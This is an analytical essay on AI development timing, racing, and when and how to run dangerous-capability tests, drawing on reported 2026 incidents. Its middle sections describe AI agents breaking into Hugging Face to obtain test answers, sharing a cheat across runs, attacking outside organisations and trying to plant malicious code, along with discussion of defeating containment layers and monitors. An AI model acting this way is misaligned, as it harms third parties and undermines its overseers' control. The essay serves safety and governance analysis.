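Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes safety research but counts only the interests of people alive today. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI capable enough to cure ageing, among other things. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. The limit would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

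That compares launching now with never launching. A developer can also wait while research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

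| Risk falls each year by | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it need not last long if progress is very fast. The last column shows how much risk is acceptable under this argument. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then by this reasoning people now alive should agree to a launch with a 19% chance of killing them all.

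Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. Until the capability exists, researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once it exists, they can study the real system and use it to help with the work. He assumes that safety then improves very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about a year, and slowly after that. He calls the initial burst a "safety windfall". Given the windfall, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

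His model of testing leads to a similar conclusion. The developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. In most cases the delay is short, but it gets longer if the system keeps failing tests.

The windfall and the idea that disaster can happen only at launch are both assumptions. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. Suppose a pause would cut the risk at launch from 20% to 5%, but studying the system during the pause carries its own risk. The pause is more worthwhile than launching at once only if the risk from studying the system is below about 16%.

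Counting future generations would also change the answer. Bostrom leaves this for later work, but notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right for someone who counts everyone who might ever live, if delay makes extinction less likely. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early and discrediting later warnings, driving development into secret programmes, or letting computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

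### If rivals scale anyway

These models have a single planner or regulator, but a real developer has rivals. Suppose six developers each plan a step with an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 74%. If one developer holds back, the chance falls only to 67%. If the danger is common to all six systems, so that either all are safe or none is, one developer's restraint does not lower the risk. That developer also gives up whatever it would have learned from its stronger system, unless its rivals publish what they find.

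Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement on this problem, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

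Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The statement asks for the means to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later, with outside support, but did not want a pause now. Other experts told her that a company cannot credibly slow down by itself, and that companies want a neutral body to check that everyone is following the same rules.

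In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace that same weekend, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a legal speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this proposal and several others.

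Any of this is difficult to put into practice. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

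### Testing or agreement

A developer might conclude that, because rivals will scale anyway, it should scale too and test as intensively as it can along the way. Some critics instead see a race as a reason to seek an agreement. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a framework for pacing AI development. They think coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush.

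The worked example supports them. Suppose a rival's system is dangerous exactly when the developer's own system is, and the rival will scale regardless. If the systems are dangerous, everyone loses 100 whether or not the developer holds. If they are safe, the developer gains 10 by scaling. The developer should therefore scale whatever a test shows, so the test's value falls from 5.6 to zero.

| What the two developers do | Expected value for each |
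|---|---|
| Both scale | −12 |
| Both agree to hold | 0 |
| Both agree to scale only after a shared test gives a pass | 5.6 |

In this example, the test is valuable because of the agreement, since a bad result could not stop the harm without one. But testing may also help bring about an agreement. Bostrom thinks that if the case for further precautions is clear and strong, a competitor may be persuaded to halt too. A company that finds evidence of danger therefore has a reason to show it to its rivals.

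The critics also disagree with Amodei about how much time an agreement must provide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

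### What stronger models have taught

This dispute is partly empirical. Which of the facts developers have learned about danger since 2023 could they have learned without stronger models?

Learning some facts does seem to have required scaling. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest simulated network, whereas Astra solved it in every completed run, so testing Sol for longer might never have revealed what Astra could do. The first reasoning models also greatly exceeded capability forecasts based on ordinary models.

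Researchers also learned important facts from models they already had. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting a common kind of flaw from 5% to 71%. AISI found that existing models could complete much longer cyber tasks when given a larger token budget. Taylor and colleagues trained models to sandbag so they could study the behavior. Much of the work on how abilities emerge used very small models.

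The break-in at Hugging Face belongs partly to each group. Nolan reports that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. Security engineers could have found the weakness in the test environment without either model. But it may have taken models this capable to show that an AI system would break into another company to get the answers to a test. OpenAI learned this by causing real harm, and in Gans's model learning from use also involves real harm.

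Researchers cannot tell from history alone how much they learned from stronger models and how much from having more time, because both increased together. A better test would be to re-examine models from 2023 and 2024 with today's methods. For each important finding, researchers could look for the weakest model that shows it when given a modern scaffold, a large token budget and extra training. This would carry little hazard, since people have already used those models for years.

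If developers can find most of what they now know in the old models, they could have learned it during a hold in 2023, and Acemoglu and Lensman's slow path looks better. If most findings appear only in the newest models, a long hold would have taught developers little. That would strengthen the case for small, regular increases of the kind a speed limit allows, at least where a small step can do only limited harm.

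The researchers would have to correct for two advantages that a developer that had held in 2023 would not have had. Stronger models may have written the modern scaffolds, as in the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiments, and a danger is much easier to find in an old model once people know from a newer one what to look for. Some of the testers should therefore work without knowing the later findings, using only methods that people could have developed without stronger models.

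## How danger rises with test intensity

The worked example assumed a hazard for each test because nobody had measured one. Several accidents in July 2026 provide some evidence, but more about what makes a test dangerous than about how often tests go wrong.

In the most serious incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

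A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The two models are about the same size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. The hazard of a test therefore depends on the model's training as well as its size.

### Which settings raised the danger

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's developers say that some of these may be impossible. During the test, agents left each other messages on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This comparison is based on discussions,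 not attacks, but OpenAI considers the unsolved tasks a significant reason why its models began to probe their surroundings.

An impossible task adds danger without adding information, since every model fails it. But some of the 198 tasks may only have been too hard for past models, and the first model to solve one would show a new ability. Evaluators should therefore drop only the tasks that nobody can show to be solvable.

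A larger computing budget makes a test both more informative and more dangerous. OpenAI let some agents use far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, and the agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the message board. Large budgets also reveal abilities that small ones do not, as AISI found on its cyber tasks. The effects of budget and difficulty are hard to separate here because the models usually kept working on tasks they could not solve.

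OpenAI also ran the test without its products' safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and a system prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the software and system prompt from its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. Evaluators have to turn classifiers off to measure dangerous abilities, because classifiers would block the tasks. With an instruction to stay within bounds, evaluators may still learn almost as much about capability, although they would not see what the model does without one. OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so the experiments do not show how much the prompt contributed.

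The number of agents also mattered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Each was supposed to work alone in a separate environment, but within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. More runs normally give evaluators more information. But contact between the agents made this test less informative as well as more dangerous, because runs that share answers are not independent and a score that comes from cheating reveals little about skill.

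The count of agents covers only one week because OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### AISI's accident

AISI had its own accident later that month, for which the number of runs is known. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

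| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 8% |

These intervals understate the uncertainty because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Even so, the same settings were probably much more dangerous with Mythos 5 than with the other models.

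AISI had switched off the classifiers and allowed open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have that access. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Correcting such mistakes would help, but some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

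### How little the incidents show about the rate

If we treat the break-in at Hugging Face as one serious accident, we still can't calculate an accident rate, because there is no reliable count of comparable test campaigns.

| Comparable campaigns | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |

Even if we knew the number of campaigns, the top of the interval would be about 200 times the bottom. If the number could be anywhere from 20 to 1,000, the rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 25%. In the worked example, the first test was worth running if *h* was below 2.8%, which is well inside that range. The smaller numbers of campaigns may be more relevant, because tests of much weaker models under gentler settings are not really comparable.

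The number of accidents is also uncertain. Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. Including that incident and AISI's would bring the count to three accidents in 100 campaigns, a rate of 3% with an interval of 0.6% to 8.5%. The evaluation group METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though some may be less serious.

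None of this gives a rate for irreversible harm, since Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and OpenAI could rebuild the systems its agents had compromised. Even if there had been 1,000 campaigns without an irreversible accident, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule. In the worked example, *h* can be at most 0.28% if such an accident would cause a loss of 10,000, so 1,000 campaigns would not be enough to show that the rate is within that limit.

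The record is even weaker evidence because most of those campaigns would have tested systems that could not have caused a catastrophe however badly the test went. In the example, *h* applies only to systems above the danger threshold, so we learn almost nothing about it from harmless tests of weaker systems. Some tests may also have caused harm that has not appeared yet.

The incidents are better evidence about whether models get out of control during a test than about whether irreversible harm follows. Suppose 3% of campaigns with a system above the threshold lead to an escape. If a tenth of those escapes end in irreversible harm, *h* is 0.3% and the first test is well worth running, but if all of them do, *h* is 3% and the test is not worth running. The events in July don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

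### Informative tests need realistic targets

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. In AISI's tests in April, Claude Mythos Preview had solved an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

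A test that a model passes every time cannot show how much further its abilities go. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy was also easier than many real targets in some ways. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI points out that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance might have improved the results.

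To learn more, evaluators now need targets with active defenders, cloud services and the clutter of a real company. The security company Irregular already tests models on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top category. Results like these make it easier to tell models apart than perfect scores do. But attackers could use a new flaw that a model finds in a real product, so a leak from such a test could do more harm than a leak from a simulation.

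Evaluators can make a target realistic without connecting it to the outside world. Zero Energy was a simulation, yet AISI considers the results good support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The main drawback is the time it takes to build a convincing network, which the next model may solve on its first attempt.

### Making tests safer

Some measures reduce the hazard with little or no loss of information. Checking that every task has a permitted solution removes tests that could only give misleading results, and AISI is adding such checks. Isolation also loses little information if evaluators supply the software an agent needs in advance. OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around both the machine and the wider cluster. Keeping agents apart also makes their results more informative, because each result is then independent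 of the others.

Stopping a run early also loses little information, since a run in which the agent has begun to attack outside targets is already a poor measure of the skill under test. OpenAI could have stopped an ExploitGym run on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about it. Staff traced the activity to the agents but advised that the run did not have to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

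AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. Faster detection would therefore have helped more than a faster shutdown.

Smaller budgets and active safeguards also reduce the hazard, but they can hide the abilities that evaluators are looking for. In the worked example, the heavy test was worth 1.6 with an *h* of 2%, and it would be worth 5.2 if isolation and monitoring cut *h* to 0.2%. If the developer instead cut the budget and left the classifiers on, and this lowered the share of dangerous systems flagged from 90% to 60%, the test would be worth nothing even if it were perfectly safe. Developers should therefore improve containment before they weaken a test.

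Developers may not have enough reason to test safely, because outsiders bear much of the harm from an escape. Regulation could change this. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says it has so far only asked for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during tests. If it does not, a developer that considers only its own losses will tend to test more dangerously than it should.

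### Will containment keep up?

The July accidents were arguably avoidable. The test environments contained broken tasks and agents that could contact each other, and people missed or dismissed early warnings. Fixing these problems would restore much of the case for hard testing, because developers could keep the large budgets and leave the classifiers off with much less danger.

The other reading is that containment weakens as models improve. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where the ability being tested is also the one a model needs to escape. Suppose a test environment has three independent layers of protection, and a system above the danger threshold causes a loss of 1,000 if it gets past all three. The value of the heavy test then depends on how often such a system can defeat each layer.

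| Chance of defeating each layer | Chance of defeating all three (*h*) | Value of the test after subtracting the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 12.5% | −19.4 |

Three layers protect very well when each one usually holds. But if the chance of defeating each layer triples from 10% to 30%, *h* rises 27-fold and the test is barely worth running. The hazard is even higher if the layers share a weakness.

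A developer can check its containment by asking a model it already trusts to attack an empty test environment, and OpenAI is developing tools to do this regularly. The check helps find mistakes, but it can't show that the environment will contain the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so a developer that had checked a similar network with Sol would have thought it secure, and Astra would then have broken through.

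Monitors also have less time to act. The median time to solve Zero Energy fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, but if the median kept falling by the same factor with each new version, it would be under an hour after three more. A rule that gives staff half an hour to receive an alert and another half hour to assess it would then be too slow.

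Both readings are partly right. Many easy improvements to containment were still available after the July accidents, so hard tests should become safer in the near term. But a developer can't assume that an environment that contained one model will contain a stronger one. The most durable protections are those that depend least on outwitting the model, such as a test network with no physical connection to any other. Even then, a sufficiently manipulative model might persuade the people running the test to take something out of the test environment.

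## Rules for ending a test campaign

The decision rule says that testing should end when no result would change what the developer does next, or when the danger of the next test would outweigh the value of what it could reveal. In practice, testers also stop because their estimate is precise enough or because time has run out, but neither is a good reason to stop near the danger threshold.

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts at a set of attack tasks. If the model succeeds in 12 of its first 20 attempts, the developer can stop, because the true rate is clearly above 10%, even though it could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Estimating the rate to within 2.5 percentage points would take about 1,500 attempts and would not change the conclusion. But if the true rate is close to 10%, the same precision gives a range of 7.5% to 12.5%, and the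 developer still doesn't know whether the model exceeds the limit.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI has released a free tool called optstop that ends evaluations automatically. *Knowing When to Stop* distinguishes its approach, stopping at a chosen precision, from rules that stop once the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The latter are closer to the decision rule, but they require evaluators to say in advance what they are trying to decide.

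As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, which is a range that contains the model's success rate with a stated probability, 97% by default. It stops if either of these is true:

- The interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose, such as 5 percentage points.
- The interval has stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line through the recent widths and checks that the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper.

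Otherwise the evaluation uses its whole planned budget. Once the interval has stopped shrinking, more attempts of the same kind would add little, but the interval may still be wide, and the developer's danger limit may lie inside it.

Some tasks finish sooner than others, so optstop needs a way to combine tasks with very different numbers of attempts. It uses a hierarchical model. For pass-or-fail tasks, if θᵢ is the success rate on task *i*, the model assumes

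ln(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σ*z*ᵢ,

where μ is the typical level for the benchmark, σ measures how much the tasks differ, and *z*ᵢ is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The tool estimates all of these together, which pulls the estimate for a task with few attempts towards the average for the benchmark.

AISI tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned attempts. It saved 57% to 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The settings were public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, not tests of dangerous abilities. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

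AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the optstop tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 attempts without this safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, and the default cut-off of 1% would not have triggered it at 2.7%. Evaluators looking for rare successes should probably raise the cut-off.

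The tool saves computing power but doesn't account for hazard. It usually reduces hazard, but only as a side effect of running fewer attempts, and the safeguard for rare successes increases hazard by adding attempts. If every attempt carried the same small chance of an accident, going from 120 attempts to 910 would make the campaign about 7.6 times as hazardous. The extra attempts are worth that increase in a sealed simulation, but may not be if the model could escape.

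### Proportionality

Regulators also need to know when to stop asking for tests. Mougan and colleagues base their answer on the EU's legal principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test gives enough information about the risk, meaning it is realistic, rigorous, specific to that risk and sensitive to changes in ability. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is equally informative. The balance depends on how risky the model appears and how much the developer can afford.

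They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only weak evidence that the model could succeed unaided. BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. Under their tiered approach, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and stop testing once it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

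Running the easy tests first saves the most effort on weak models. A near-threshold system will pass them, so the regulator soon reaches the most demanding tests, where hazard matters most. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, which is also part of EU law, favours continuing to test until confidence is adequate. Near the threshold, precaution may instead favour stopping, because the test itself could cause the harm.

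The simplest remedy would be to count a test's hazard as part of its burden. The necessity requirement would then rule out a test with open internet access whenever an isolated test would be equally informative.

### How often developers have to test

Developers' rules cover when to begin testing in more detail than when to end it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies cover how often to evaluate models.

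Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the original case for safety.

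OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for tests during development and before release. Because OpenAI releases models often, it relies on automated tests and occasionally checks them with deeper studies. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis for managing its most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

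In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed one of these rules. It had required comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model, and it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

One of Google DeepMind's exceptions fits the decision rule well because it covers a case where the assessment's result could not change the decision. The company may skip the assessment before a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if it would accept the release even for a model above the threshold.

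### How to set a safety buffer

Developers cannot test continuously, so a model might cross the threshold between tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual solution. The developer chooses a safety buffer, measured in months or in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). It then works out which test results would indicate that a model is one buffer below the threshold, and starts preparing safeguards when a model reaches those results.

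The buffer has to cover the longest possible gap between tests plus the time needed to prepare safeguards. Suppose the danger threshold is the ability to complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 56 hours, and safeguards take three months to prepare.

| Time for the model's task length to double | Time between tests | Alarm needed at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 14 hours |
| 4 months | 1 month | 28 hours |
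| 2 months | 5 months | 3.5 hours |

Testing more often allows a smaller buffer but adds hazard, while faster progress requires a much larger buffer. The buffer also has to cover abilities that the tests fail to bring out. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget made the measured task length seven times as long. If better elicitation would have the same effect, the alarm has to be set at 2 hours instead of 14. According to the Google DeepMind paper, how much elicitation is enough is an open question.

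Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer. The company dropped the number in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set a precise size. Google DeepMind's framework still refers to a buffer without giving its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version with similar wording 10% on evaluation frequency, because Google DeepMind had not explained what the buffer was or how it decided when to test.

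Google DeepMind may also move an alarm that has gone off if it judges that the model is still far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense after a false alarm, but unless the company publishes the size of its buffer, outsiders cannot tell whether it has corrected an error or used up its margin. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with enough margin to allow for the uncertainty.

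### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

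Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. In all three companies, the decision whether to test further rests with people who work for the company that a delay would hurt.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

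A developer that can't show that a model is below the threshold can stop trying and protect the model as if it were above. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which are for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule that out as it had for earlier models. The protections include both classifiers that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the weights.

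Anthropic had already changed its policy in October 2024 to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of results from a fixed list of tests. Under such a rule, a company that cannot prove a model is safe must apply the protections, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic also made the protections easier to achieve. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect about a week before the release, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The company argued that dangerous users were more likely to trick the model than to steal it.

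In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability, one level below Critical, to ChatGPT agent, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The stakes were higher with Astra in August 2026, when OpenAI tightened security before it had finished testing the model for Critical cyber capability. OpenAI later released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview*. Tightening security first was sensible because the isolation and monitoring that protect against a dangerous model also make the next test safer.

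Precautions have drawbacks even if the model turns out to be harmless. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The worked example shows when precautions are better than another test. Scaling a dangerous system without safeguards loses 100. The developer can either scale now with safeguards or test first and then choose the best option.

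| Safeguards available | Value of scaling now with them | Extra value of testing first | Test pays if *h* is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the developer holds | 0 | 5.6 | 2.8% |
| Cost 3, cut the loss to 20 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3% |
| Cost 3, cut the loss to 5 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| Cost 1, cut the loss to 5 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.4% |

With cheap, effective safeguards, even a slightly hazardous test isn't worth running.

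Safeguards that cost 3 justify scaling only if they cut the loss by at least three-quarters. If they cut it only by half, scaling with them is worth −5, so the developer should hold unless a test is safe enough to run. Safeguards are likely to be this weak for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because users can remove them. They would also be this weak if the model could defeat its developer's monitoring.

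### Does any framework require a halt?

OpenAI's framework has the clearest requirement. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

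Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The current policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the delay lasts only while that lead remains significant. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

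Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before external release, but not before further development. It does require adequate security for the model's weights before further development, although the company itself judges what is adequate.

OpenAI's response to Astra is the closest any of the three has publicly come to applying such a rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The rule contributed only to a partial hold of a few weeks, since smaller training runs went ahead and the largest one restarted before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

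Anthropic's conditions allow it to continue in a close race with careless rivals. If it would continue regardless of a test's results, the test would be useful only for choosing safeguards.
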